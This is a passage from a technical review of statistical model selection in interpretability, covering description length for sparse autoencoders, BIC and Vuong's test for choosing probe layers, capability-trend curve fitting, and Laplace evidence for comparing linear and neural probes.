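Description length can also discourage some feature splitting, in which a wider SAE replaces a general latent with several specialised ones. Ayonrinde and colleagues mention an SAE with dozens of latents for the letter P in different contexts. Their toy model has two features, A and B, each present or absent. One SAE has a latent for each feature. Another has three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together, and only one can be active at a time. Both SAEs reconstruct the data equally well, but the one with three latents always has the lower L0.

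The table applies their formulas to features that are each present on 10% of tokens.

| A and B together | Correlation | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens | 0 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% of tokens | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

The description length is shorter with two latents when the features are independent, and with three when they are strongly correlated. At these frequencies, the switch happens at a correlation of only about 0.16. A third decoder vector with 768 weights adds to the description length, but in the second row the saving of 0.25 bits per token would offset this after about 22,000 tokens.

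This preference depends on the coding scheme. The formulas encode each latent separately, which wastes bits when latents are correlated. A code that used the correlation would need only 0.680 bits with two latents, and the reason for splitting would disappear. For hierarchies such as animals and birds, Ayonrinde and colleagues propose a related scheme that sends the bird latent only when the animal latent is active. This always takes fewer bits than separate latents for birds and other animals, although it raises L0.

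### Dictionaries of blocks

A latent that is a single direction is a poor fit for a concept that varies continuously. Earlier researchers had found that InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, has many neurons and SAE latents that each respond to curves in a narrow range of orientations. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) grouped directions into blocks that switch on together, and a single block covered every orientation.

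To choose the block size, they trained 288 dictionaries on DINOv3, another image network, and compared their description lengths. The description length is the total number of bits needed to name the active blocks, give the coordinates inside them, correct the remaining error to within a fixed tolerance, and send the dictionary. Because this total includes the bits for correcting the error, dictionaries can be compared even if some reconstruct better than others.

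Blocks save the most bits when identifying which directions are active. With 8,192 blocks of three directions, choosing 16 active blocks takes about 164 bits. An SAE that chose 48 of the same 24,576 directions individually would need about 497 bits.

The formula also contains BIC's penalty, spread over N tokens:

½ log₂ N × G b (d − b) / N,

for G blocks of b directions in a d-dimensional space. Each block counts as b(d − b) parameters instead of bd, because many sets of directions span the same subspace and the choice among them makes no difference to the reconstruction.

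For blocks with perpendicular directions, the description was shortest at two to four dimensions when the tolerance was 20% of the variance. Fel and colleagues took this tolerance from a separate test, in which classification and segmentation hardly worsened until the activations had lost that much variance. For blocks without the perpendicularity constraint, the best size was one to three dimensions, where a block of one is a single direction. The minima were shallow and the grid of sizes was coarse, so the researchers trust only the general finding that moderate blocks shorten the description. Consistent with this finding, a separate measurement showed that blocks with 16 dimensions available used about three on average.

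### Penalties derived from priors

Training hundreds of dictionaries to compare their lengths is expensive. A penalty inside the training objective could instead remove unneeded entries during a single run. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation*, minimise

squared error + λ₁ × (sum of all activation strengths) + λ₂ × (sum of each entry's largest activation).

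The last term adds a penalty for each dictionary entry that at least one data vector uses, which favors leaving entries unused. They derive the objective by giving the codes a prior and finding the most probable codes, and they describe it as asymptotically equivalent to Bayesian model selection.

Their derivation of that equivalence shows only that the most probable solution is also the shortest message under the chosen priors. It does not average over the dictionary's weights, the step that produces the ln n term in BIC, and its penalty for each dictionary entry does not depend on how many weights the entry has.

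Zhao, Tang and Li (2026), in *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning*, develop the method and test it on small image patches. The method started with 128 entries and used 19, with a reconstruction error of 0.099. An SAE used 61, with an error of 0.104. The difference in error is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so the main gain is the smaller dictionary. The patches have only 64 pixels, and the result may not carry over to a language model's activations.

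### Is a shorter description more interpretable?

The argument that a shorter description is a better explanation rests on Occam's razor: a short description has to exploit real structure in the data, and an explanation should identify that structure. GPT-2 itself is a counterexample, because anyone who has the network can recompute its activations exactly from the text. Specifying each token takes at most 15.6 bits, and sending the network's roughly 124 million parameters at 16 bits each adds 6.6 bits per token over 300 million tokens. The total of about 22 bits per token is far below the SAE's 1,405, but a researcher learns nothing from this description about what the activations mean.

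Ayonrinde and colleagues exclude such descriptions by also requiring independent additivity, which means that each latent can be understood separately and the explanation of several active latents is the sum of their individual explanations. This requirement is reasonable because nobody could study every combination of 25,000 latents. But Ayonrinde and colleagues consider any linear decoder to meet it, so it doesn't help in choosing among ordinary SAEs.

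A poorly chosen error tolerance can favor the wrong dictionary even when the true features are known. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated artificial activations from 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. When they allowed only five active latents, a trained SAE mixed correlated features and had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features. Both have the same bound on code length, about 63 bits with B = 7. If the tolerance is 2.73, the wrong dictionary meets it with five active latents, while the true one needs more latents and therefore more bits. A strict tolerance would avoid this mistake, but description length does not determine how strict it should be.

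Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also object that the method cannot choose L0 at a given width, because it requires SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction. The error term that Fel and colleagues use largely removes this problem, although the result still depends on the tolerance. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring how similar the decoder's directions are, since latents that mix the same features point in similar directions. In their simulations, average similarity was lowest at the true L0. In two small language models, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probes worked best near that value. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. Average similarity can be nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so they recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low.

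Even at a well-chosen size, an SAE can learn different dictionaries from different random starting points, as the earlier comparison showed. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats stability between training runs as a minimum requirement for interpretability. If two runs produce different dictionaries with almost the same description length, the criterion gives little reason to prefer one set of latents.

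The experiments on DINOv3 give some support to the argument. Fel and colleagues picked the single block or SAE latent that best detected each class of image, and blocks did better than latents at every level of sparsity they tested. This advantage grew with block size, but description length was shortest at a moderate size, so the best dictionary may depend on which measure is used.

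## Choosing between layers: candidates that are not nested

Deciding what to count as a parameter, the hard part of using BIC on a dictionary, is not a problem when a researcher fits the same probe at two layers of one network to find out which layer represents a concept better. Suppose she has 1,000 labelled statements. At layers 12 and 20, she reduces the activations to the ten directions in which they vary most, which requires no labels, and fits a logistic regression with ten weights and an offset. She reduces them because probes on the full activations could fit the labels perfectly at both layers, and the comparison would then end in a tie.

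Both probes have k = 11 and n = 1,000, so both pay a penalty of 76, and

BIC₁₂ − BIC₂₀ = −2 × (ln L₁₂ − ln L₂₀).

When two probes have the same number of parameters k, BIC and AIC both pick the layer with the higher training likelihood. This is more reasonable than it sounds, because neither probe had more parameters with which to fit noise.

The terms that BIC drops need not cancel, though. If activations at layer 20 are twice as large and the researcher puts the same prior on the raw weights at both layers, that prior is effectively twice as wide for layer 20. This lowers layer 20's log evidence by up to 10 ln 2, or 6.9 nats, which is about 14 points of BIC. Rescaling every input to a variance of one removes the discrepancy. L2 regularisation can also give the two probes different effective numbers of parameters, even though they have the same number of weights.

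### Why equally good layers rarely tie

For each statement i, let d_i be the log-probability that the layer-12 probe gives to the correct label, minus the log-probability that the layer-20 probe gives to it. If the two probabilities are 0.90 and 0.55, d_i is 0.49 nats. The difference in log-likelihood between the two probes is the sum of the d_i.

When one candidate is nested in the other and its extra parameter is irrelevant, the two fits converge as the sample grows. Each d_i shrinks, and their sum stays bounded. Twice the gain from an irrelevant latent exceeds 10 in about one sample in 640, however large the sample.

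Probes at different layers read different activations, so they can disagree about individual statements even if they are equally good on average. The d_i then have a mean of zero but do not shrink as n grows. If they are independent with standard deviation σ, their sum has a standard deviation of σ√n. With σ = 0.5 nats and n = 1,000, this standard deviation is 15.8 nats, or about 32 points of BIC.

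| Examples | Standard deviation of the BIC difference | Chance that two equally good layers differ by more than 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 32 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 92% |
| 100,000 | 316 | 97% |

So three out of four samples of 1,000 examples would give "very strong" evidence for one of two equally good layers, although a new sample would be as likely to favour the other. Larger samples would give such misleading evidence more often.

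Biologists met the same problem when they compared evolutionary trees and found implausibly high probabilities for trees that contradicted one another. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, reproduce the problem with a fair coin and two wrong models, one giving heads a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.6. One of the models has a posterior probability above 99% in 73% of datasets after 1,000 tosses, and in 99% of datasets after a million. Each toss moves the log-likelihood difference up or down by 0.41 nats, so the example is close to the one with σ = 0.5.

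Yang and Zhu show that posterior probabilities pile up at 0 and 1 only when the two models make different predictions at their best-fitting parameters. If the predictions coincide, the posterior probability still varies from one dataset to another, but without piling up at those extremes. Probes on neighbouring layers tend to agree on individual statements, so comparing them should be less prone to this problem than comparing probes on distant layers.

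### Which layer wins in the long run

If neither probe is the true model, BIC still converges on something. Write p*(y|s) for the true probability of label y given statement s, and p_A(y|s) for the probability from the probe at layer A with the best possible weights. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the probe from the truth is

D_A = E[ln p*(y|s)] − E[ln p_A(y|s)],

where the average is over new labelled statements. The first term is the same for every layer, so the layer with the smallest divergence is the one whose best probe has the lowest expected log loss. Its advantage in log-likelihood grows in proportion to n, which eventually exceeds fluctuations of order √n. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, describe this convergence on the closest model as one of the attractions of Bayesian comparison.

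BIC can need a lot of data to pick the better layer reliably. Suppose layer 12 is better by 0.01 nats per example, with σ still at 0.5. With 1,000 examples, BIC picks layer 12 in 74% of samples and favors layer 20 by more than 10 points in 17%. A 95% chance of picking layer 12 would require about 6,800 examples. Yang and Zhu found a similar range in which Bayesian model selection is confident but unreliable. When they changed one coin model from 0.4 to 0.42, making it the less wrong of the two, the worse model still received over 99% posterior probability in 15% of datasets of 1,000 tosses.

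The Bayes factor makes layer 12 look almost certain because it assumes that one of the candidates is true. If the layer-20 probe were true, the chance that a rival fixed in advance would beat it by 20 nats would be at most e^(−20). Without that assumption, the bound does not apply. The d_i can also show that the assumption is wrong. If the layer-12 probe were true and the d_i were roughly normal with σ = 0.5, their mean would have to be about σ²/2, or 0.125 nats, giving layer 12 a lead of about 125 nats over 1,000 examples. A lead of only 20 nats is therefore good evidence that neither probe is true, although under BIC it gives a Bayes factor of 485 million in favour of layer 12.

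Oelrich and colleagues calculated how much the log Bayes factor varies between samples in linear regression. The variance grows with the difference between the two models' best predictions and with the number of parameters they do not share. It also grows if the models understate the noise in the data. They then resampled the data behind two published analyses. One had compared nine models of the economy and given one of them a probability of 99%. In about a third of the resampled datasets, some model passed 99%, and five different models did so at least once.

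The second analysis is similar to choosing a layer. Neuroscientists had asked which of three brain regions receives auditory input when people listen to speech, and their analysis of 25 people gave one region a probability of 1.00. A noticeable share of the resampled datasets gave conclusive evidence for a different region. A researcher can run the same check on layers by resampling the labelled statements, refitting the probes and counting how often each layer is selected.

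Adding candidates increases the risk that a bad one will win by chance. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) explains that this is more likely when the model is wrong, because log-likelihood ratios then settle down more slowly. If 32 layers were all equally good and every pair differed as in the example, the winner would typically beat the average layer by about 46 BIC points. Real layers are correlated with their neighbours, which reduces this lead.

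### Vuong's test

The usual remedy is to measure the fluctuation instead of assuming a fixed scale. Vuong (1989), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests for Model Selection and Non-nested Hypotheses*, tests whether two candidates are equally close to the truth in KL divergence, without requiring either to be true. For non-nested candidates the statistic is

Z = Σ d_i / (ω̂ √n),

where ω̂ is the sample standard deviation of the d_i. If the candidates are equally close, Z approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples. A value above 1.96 favours the first candidate at the usual 5% level, and a value below −1.96 favours the second.

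With ω̂ = 0.5 and 1,000 examples, one layer has to lead by 31 nats, or 62 points of BIC, to pass the test. The lead of 20 nats gives Z = 1.26 and a p-value of 0.21, so it is weak evidence that layer 12 is better. But if the two probes agreed more closely and ω̂ were 0.1, the same lead would give Z = 6.3. BIC gives the same answer in both cases because it depends only on the sum of the d_i, not on their spread.

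If the candidates have different numbers of parameters, the researcher can subtract half the difference in their BIC penalties from the sum. The test also assumes independent examples. The deception data in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* come in pairs that share a fact and differ only in whether the system prompt calls the assistant honest or deceptive. For such data, the researcher should add up the d_i within each pair and treat the pair as one observation.

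Two layers' probes overlap as families, because each gives the same constant guess when all its weights are zero. If neither layer contains any linear information about the label, both best fits are that guess. The true spread of the d_i is then zero, and Z is no longer approximately normal. Vuong therefore tests first whether the spread is zero and computes Z only if it is not. *A nondegenerate Vuong test and post selection confidence intervals for semi/nonparametric models* (Liao and Shi, 2020) develops a version that does not need this preliminary test and has the correct error rate in large samples for overlapping candidates.

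Comparing all 32 layers with each other involves 496 pairs, and at the 5% level about 25 pairs would differ significantly even if every layer were equally good. It is easier to fix one reference layer in advance and compare the other 31 with it. Dividing the 5% level by 31 to account for the 31 comparisons raises the threshold for Z to about 3.2.

### Penalties that grow faster than ln n

Researchers sometimes want the smaller of two equally good candidates. With enough data, BIC's penalty ensures this choice only if the candidates are nested, because the larger one's gain in fit is then bounded while the penalty grows as ln n. If they are not nested, the difference in fit can grow as √n, which is faster than the penalty.

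Suppose layers 12 and 20 are equally good, but the researcher uses 10 directions at layer 12 and 20 directions at layer 20. The larger probe's penalty is 10 ln n higher, and fitting noise offsets about 10 points of that on average. With σ = 0.5 as before, BIC selects the smaller probe less reliably as the sample grows.

| Examples | Extra penalty | Standard deviation of the difference in fit | Chance that BIC picks the smaller probe |
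|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 69 | 32 | 97% |
| 10,000 | 92 | 100 | 79% |
| 100,000 | 115 | 316 | 63% |
| 10 million | 161 | 3,162 | 52% |

Sin and White (1996), in *Information criteria for selecting possibly misspecified parametric models*, worked out how large a penalty ensures that the smaller of two equally good candidates is chosen. As Nguyen (2023) restates their result in *PanIC*, the difference between the two candidates' penalties must grow faster than √n. It must also grow more slowly than n, or it would eventually exclude better candidates. A penalty such as BIC's is sufficient if the log-likelihood difference between equally good candidates stays bounded, which Sin and White expect mainly when the candidates are nested.

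A penalty of α√(n ln n) nats per parameter satisfies the condition for any positive constant α. With α = 1 and 1,000 examples, it adds 83 nats per parameter, about 24 times BIC's penalty, and would exclude many useful parameters. With α = 0.04, it is about the same as BIC's penalty at this sample size. Both values satisfy the theorem's condition, so the theorem gives little guidance on which penalty to use with 1,000 examples.

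If both probes have 11 parameters, a penalty on the number of parameters cannot favour either one. A researcher who prefers early layers could penalise depth instead, since Nguyen's proof requires only that the candidates have an order and that the penalty rises along it. She would have to justify that preference on other grounds, for example that a monitor on an early layer needs less computation because it can run before the network has finished.

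In *Maximum Likelihood Criterion for Non-nested Model Selection*, Tsao (2026) draws the opposite conclusion and drops the penalty. He argues that overfitting is a danger only among nested candidates, so we should choose the model with the highest likelihood from a short list of unrelated ones. He simulated samples of 50 observations from a one-parameter exponential distribution and from a two-parameter log-normal, then used each criterion to choose between the two distributions.

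| True distribution | Errors with raw likelihood | Errors with AIC | Errors with BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 14.1% | 7.6% | 3.6% |
| Log-normal | 4.0% | 10.1% | 19.5% |

BIC's penalty mostly moves errors from one case to the other. If the two distributions were equally common, the average error rates would be 9.0% for raw likelihood, 8.8% for AIC and 11.6% for BIC. The simulation therefore gives some support for a lighter penalty than BIC's, but little for removing the penalty entirely. When one candidate was nested in the other, raw likelihood always chose the larger, as expected.

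Tsao's claim that only nested candidates overfit does not carry over to probes of different sizes. A full probe on 3,584 activations at layer 20 can fit 1,024 random labels perfectly, so choosing by raw likelihood would always select it over a ten-direction probe at layer 12, even though the smaller probe is not nested in it. Tsao avoids this case in his proof by keeping the candidates fixed as n grows and assuming that one of them is true.

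### How probe studies choose a layer

Recent studies choose layers by held-out performance. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to BIC, choosing the layer with the lowest log loss on a calibration set. When the probes have equal k, this replaces the training likelihood in BIC with a held-out likelihood. The study chooses a layer separately for each of 12 networks and each dataset, without using the test data.

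Most other papers compare layers by AUROC. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, the best layer for detection depended on the behaviour, and it could come well after the layer where adding a probe's direction best changed the network's behaviour. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) saved computation by testing every fifth layer of Llama-3.3-70B, then kept the five with the best average AUROC when tested across domains, and only then compared types of probe.

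The best layer also depends on the dataset. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) reports that, at one of the two token positions tested, the median best layer for detecting hallucinations was 58% of the way through the network on TriviaQA (trivia questions) and 83% on MedQA (medical questions). *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) found no layer that was best across tasks and avoids choosing one by giving its classifier activations from all layers.

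Choosing the best of several layers and reporting its score on the same data exaggerates performance, but the effect can be small. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, probed 12 layers in each of 16 networks for facts about spelling, such as a word's last letter. They chose each fold's layer using the other folds. Reporting the highest accuracy over layers instead would have raised the result by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task.

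The choice of layer can be unreliable even when the score has little bias. If many layers are about equally good, picking the wrong one barely reduces accuracy. *BLADE* (2026), which presents a method for ending a network's reasoning once it has enough to answer, selects four layers for its probe. The paper repeated this selection ten times on the same data split. For the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, two selections had an average overlap of 0.12, measured as shared layers divided by all layers in either set. Two sets of four that share a single layer score 0.14, and random sets would average about 0.07. The AUROC hardly changed between runs, and the paper suggests that the relevant information is spread redundantly over the network's depth.

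Other tasks do have a clear peak. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trained probes at every layer to detect whether a network had been exposed to malicious instructions hidden in its input. AUROC was high across a broad range of layers in some networks and a narrower range in others. The paper recommends choosing the layer using a small, separate calibration set.

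Held-out scoring corrects for overfitting but does not remove the √n fluctuation. With σ = 0.5 and 200 held-out examples, the average difference between two equally good layers has a standard deviation of 0.035 nats per example, several times the real advantage of 0.01 in the earlier example. This hardly matters for a detector, but a researcher who claims that a network represents something at layer 20 should show the scores for all layers and the uncertainty in their differences.

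The whole curve can also contain more than one peak. Acharya and colleagues found an early rise in accuracy at about 10% of the network's depth, similar in networks of every size, and a second rise past the halfway point that was much stronger in larger networks. Reporting only the best layer would have merged two signals that behave differently. The choice of layer also matters if the researcher later intervenes there. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* chose each feature's peak layer on validation data and erased the feature there, so a poorly determined peak makes the site of the causal test somewhat arbitrary.

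### Trends in AI capability

Forecasters face the same problem when they fit different curves to one series of benchmark results. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight types of curve on four measures of capability. One measure was the time horizon from the evaluation group METR, defined as the length of task, in human working time, that a network completes half the time. Some of the curves are nested, such as a straight line inside a quadratic, but others are not, such as an exponential and a hyperbola.

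Epoch AI used BIC only to decide whether its piecewise linear trend should have a breakpoint. It compared the eight shapes by forecasting. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured the curve's error on results from the following six months, then added one observation and repeated the process. On three of the four measures, two separate straight lines forecast best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with progress two to three times as fast among reasoning models. On the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, a single straight line did best.

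Epoch AI tested the robustness of these rankings by dropping observations and checking whether a different curve ranked first. Several accelerating curves stayed close to the best, so the analysis supports an acceleration but not a precise growth rate. This procedure is less formal than Vuong's test, but both address whether a small change in the data would change which candidate ranks first.

Forecasting suits this problem better than BIC because the series are short, successive results are not independent, and nobody thinks any of the eight curves is the true process. Hsu, Ing and Tong (2019), in *On model selection from a finite family of possibly misspecified time series*, remarked that the case where every candidate model may be wrong had received little attention, despite the vast literature on model selection.

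Fit to past data can be very misleading when candidates are not nested. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted curves to METR's time horizons for 15 leading networks. An S-shaped curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, and put the start of the slowdown in June 2025. But METR had fitted its curve to the logarithm of the time horizon, while the errors were measured on the original scale, where the few largest values dominate. The researchers warn that the curves are not directly comparable. BIC would not have fixed this unless both candidates were first expressed as probability distributions over the same quantity. Two months later, Epoch AI found that even the logarithm of the time horizon was growing faster than before, which is hard to reconcile with a slowdown from mid-2025, although none of the eight curves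 it tried was S-shaped.

Even the one decision that Epoch AI left to BIC falls outside the standard theory. A trend whose slope changes at date τ can be written as

y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ) + error,

where c is the change in slope. The straight line is nested in this model, at c = 0. But if c is zero, τ has no effect on the predictions, and every date fits equally well. The likelihood is then flat in the direction of τ, its curvature there is zero, and there is no single best-fitting date. According to Nguyen, Sin and White's theorems require both a unique best fit and positive curvature, so they do not cover a breakpoint when the true trend is straight.

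The software also fits the date by searching, trying many possible breakpoints and keeping the one that improves the fit most, much as a researcher might search a dictionary for the best latent. Twice the gain in log-likelihood therefore does not follow the usual chi-squared distribution. With 20 observations, BIC adds 3.0 for the change in slope and another 3.0 for its date, but the Laplace derivation does not justify the second amount if the slope never changed. If the slope did change, the data can determine the date, but only roughly when the change is small. Epoch AI's use of BIC was fairly safe because the piecewise trend was still compared with the other seven curves on later data, where a spurious breakpoint would tend to worsen its forecasts.

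## Choosing between linear and neural probes

A neural probe can detect properties that depend on combinations of activations, but it has far more weights than a linear probe, and plain BIC will nearly always reject it for that reason alone.

Suppose the layer has 768 activations and the researcher has 10,000 examples with two equally common labels. A neural probe with one hidden layer of 100 units and two outputs has

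768 × 100 + 100 + 100 × 2 + 2 = 77,102

parameters, so its BIC penalty is about 710,000. A perfect fit improves −2 ln L by only 2 × 10,000 × ln 2 = 13,863 compared with guessing. BIC would therefore reject this probe whatever the activations contained, and it would take about 753,000 examples before even a perfect fit could beat the guess. To beat a linear probe with 10,000 examples, the neural probe would have to lower the average training loss by about 35 nats per example, when a constant guess loses only 0.69.

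Whether the linear probe can beat the guess depends on how we count its parameters. With two outputs it has 1,538 parameters and a penalty of 14,165, so it could not beat the guess either. But adding the same amount to both outputs' scores doesn't change the probabilities, so only 769 of those parameters are free. If we count only the free parameters, the penalty is 7,083, and the linear probe beats the guess if its average training loss is below 0.34 nats.

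### Evidence with the curvature left in

*Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* uses the Laplace approximation too, but keeps the terms that BIC drops. The method starts by giving the probe's weights a Gaussian prior with variance 1/λ, which amounts to L2 regularisation of strength λ. Each layer of the probe has its own λ, but a single one keeps the formulas short. Written out term by term, the Laplace formula for a regularised probe with fitted weights ŵ is

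−2 ln Z ≈ −2 ln L(ŵ) + λ‖ŵ‖² − k ln λ + ln|H + λI|,

where H is the curvature of the negative log-likelihood.

| Part of the score | Laplace evidence | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | −2 ln L at the regularised weights | −2 ln L at the maximum-likelihood weights |
| Size of the weights | λ‖ŵ‖² | Dropped |
| Width of the prior | −k ln λ | Dropped |
| Curvature | ln\|H + λI\| | k ln n |

The last two terms combine into the sum of ln(1 + h_j/λ) over the eigenvalues h_j of H, as in the earlier formula for linear probes. A direction that the data do not constrain therefore adds nothing to the score, whereas BIC adds 9.2 for it.

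For a neural probe, H can have negative eigenvalues, and with 77,102 parameters it has nearly six billion entries. The method replaces it with the Gauss–Newton approximation

H ≈ JᵀΛJ,

where J holds the derivatives of the probe's outputs with respect to its weights, and Λ the curvature of the negative log-likelihood with respect to those outputs. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and with 10,000 examples and two labels at most 10,000 of its eigenvalues are above zero. To reduce the size, the method treats each layer of the probe separately and writes its part of H as a Kronecker product of two small matrices. The determinant then requires only their eigenvalues. For the 768 × 100 weights of the hidden layer, the small matrices have 768 and 100 rows, while the full block has 76,800.

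After every pass through the data, the method takes 100 gradient steps on λ to increase the estimated evidence. If we treat the curvature as fixed, the best λ satisfies

λ‖ŵ‖² = Σ h_j / (h_j + λ),

so the size term ends up equal to the effective number of parameters. Finally, the method compares probes with no hidden layer, one and two, and keeps the one with the highest evidence.

Suppose, for illustration, that the data constrain 300 directions of the neural probe, each with h_j = 20λ, and leave the rest free. The size and curvature terms then add up to about 1,200, compared with BIC's penalty of 710,000. If a linear probe has 100 such directions, its terms add up to about 400. The neural probe then scores better if it improves the log-likelihood by more than about 800 nats, or 0.08 nats per example, which is quite possible.

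### How far to trust the estimate

With 300 effective parameters and 10,000 examples, the theorems on the Laplace approximation offer no guarantee, so the case for the method is mostly empirical. Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021) developed the estimator in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, building on a 1992 proposal by David MacKay. They trained around 40 image classifiers of different widths and depths on each dataset and ranked them by estimated evidence. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs, the rank correlation with test accuracy was 97%. On FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, it was 69%. Immer and colleagues think this is because the estimated evidence was often higher for a much smaller classifier than for a slightly more accurate one.

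They also used the evidence to tune regularisation on eight small regression datasets and matched or beat cross-validation on six. On one of the other two, the test loss was 1.48 with the Kronecker approximation and 5.89 with the full Gauss–Newton matrix, while the cross-validated methods scored between 1.01 and 2.30. The full matrix is the more exact of the two but gave the worse result, so the method can fail for reasons other than a crude approximation.

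A neural probe's likelihood also has many equivalent peaks, because swapping two hidden units, or flipping the sign of every weight into and out of a tanh unit, leaves the predictions unchanged. If all 100 units are in use, there are 100! × 2¹⁰⁰ identical peaks, and the Laplace formula counts only one. If the peaks are well separated, the true log evidence is higher by the logarithm of that number, or 433 nats, more than the 400 nats in the example. With only ten of the 100 units in use, the correction is about 50 nats. The correction always favours the neural probe, so a narrow win for a linear probe is weak evidence for choosing it.

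Tuning λ has the opposite effect, making the probe look better than it is. Strictly speaking, the evidence should average over plausible values of λ instead of using the best one. The effect is small with one λ per layer, but it could be large with a separate λ for every weight.

### Results on 28 tasks

*Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* applies the method to 28 tasks. In the token tasks, the probe predicts a word's part of speech, tense, number or case, and in the arc tasks it names the grammatical relation between two words. Both types of task cover six languages: English, Arabic, Turkish, Marathi, German and Chinese. Four English tasks use whole sentences or passages, including BoolQ (answering yes-or-no questions) and RTE (deciding whether one statement follows from another). The neural probes' hidden layers have 100 tanh units.

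For the token and arc tasks, the study compares four representations:

- multilingual BERT, a language network whose vector for a word depends on the sentence around it
- fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector built from fragments of its spelling
- a fixed random vector for each distinct word, which conveys only the word's identity
- fresh random noise for every example, which conveys nothing

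Noise never had higher evidence than a trained representation. The best probe for noise was always linear, presumably because a probe given noise can only predict the most common label. This check is useful but easy, since held-out accuracy would also distinguish pure noise from a trained representation. An untrained network would be a harder test because the input word can still be identified from its activations.

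For the other representations, a probe with at least one hidden layer usually had the highest evidence on token and arc tasks, which counts against choosing linear probes by default. On BoolQ and RTE, a linear probe had the highest evidence for every representation. However, that evidence was barely higher than for noise, so the probes were probably ignoring their input, and the result does not show that the networks represent the answers linearly. The study represented each passage by the average of its token vectors, which may have lost the relevant information.

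FastText had higher evidence than BERT for tense, and for every token task in Turkish. Turkish builds words by adding suffixes, so fragments of spelling are very informative. BERT had higher evidence for case in the other five languages and for grammatical relations in all six. In the sentence tasks, which used a different set of networks, T5 had the highest evidence.

The study also varied the regularisation of linear probes on German part-of-speech tasks. With weak regularisation, the gap between training and test loss grew and the evidence fell, so the evidence revealed the overfitting without test data. When each weight in an English probe had its own λ, the fitted λ values formed two groups, and those in one group were large enough to effectively remove their weights, suggesting that even a linear probe on BERT needs only some of its inputs.

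### Control tasks

In 2019 and 2020, researchers proposed several other ways to decide how complex a probe should be. Hewitt and Liang's proposal, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, was to measure how well a probe can learn labels that have nothing to do with grammar. They gave each distinct word a random part of speech and used that label wherever the word appeared. They then defined

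selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and recommended probes that score well on both accuracy and selectivity. The results below are for the first layer of ELMo, an early language network.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

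The large neural probe gains a tenth of a point on the real task, but its control score shows that it could easily have done so by memorising words. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on the control task's random labels, because two of its tests disagree. The paper obtains labels by prompting the network instead of training a classifier on its activations. This method reaches 74.5% accuracy on the control task, only 19.8 points below the real task, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison. Another test in the paper had suggested the opposite. Since the random label depends only on the word, a layer that represents words clearly makes the control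 task easier. Hewitt and Liang's results fit this explanation. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second, perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first.

Zhu and Rudzicz make the difficulty precise by replacing accuracy with cross-entropy, the average log loss. Up to a constant,

control loss − real loss = information about the labels in the activations + (probe's shortfall on the control task − its shortfall on the real task),

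where the shortfall is the KL divergence between the true label probabilities and the probe's. Selectivity therefore measures the information correctly only if the probe falls equally short on both tasks, and nobody can measure the shortfalls.

"An Information Theoretic View on Selecting Linguistic Probes" shows that selectivity, which randomises the labels, has nearly the same error as a rival criterion that randomises the activations. The paper concludes that the two criteria agree closely in practice, but across more than 10,000 probe settings the rank correlations between them were only 0.09 to 0.16. Within a single criterion, the correlations between rankings by accuracy and by cross-entropy were 0.06 to 0.18. A ranking of probes by selectivity may therefore change a lot with how the researcher measures it.

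Splitting the vocabulary between the training and test sets is a simpler way to prevent memorised word labels from raising a probe's test score. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* does this in its token tasks, where no test word appears in the training data.

### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) replaced accuracy with description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who has the activations but not the trained probe. They measured it with two codes.

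Their variational code sends the probe explicitly. With a prior α over the weights and a distribution β that expresses how precisely each weight needs to be known, its length is

KL(β‖α) − average over β of log₂ L.

The first term of the variational code length is the length needed to encode the weights, and a weight that can take almost any value adds almost nothing to it. The negative of the total length is a lower bound on the log evidence, the quantity that the Laplace method approximates.

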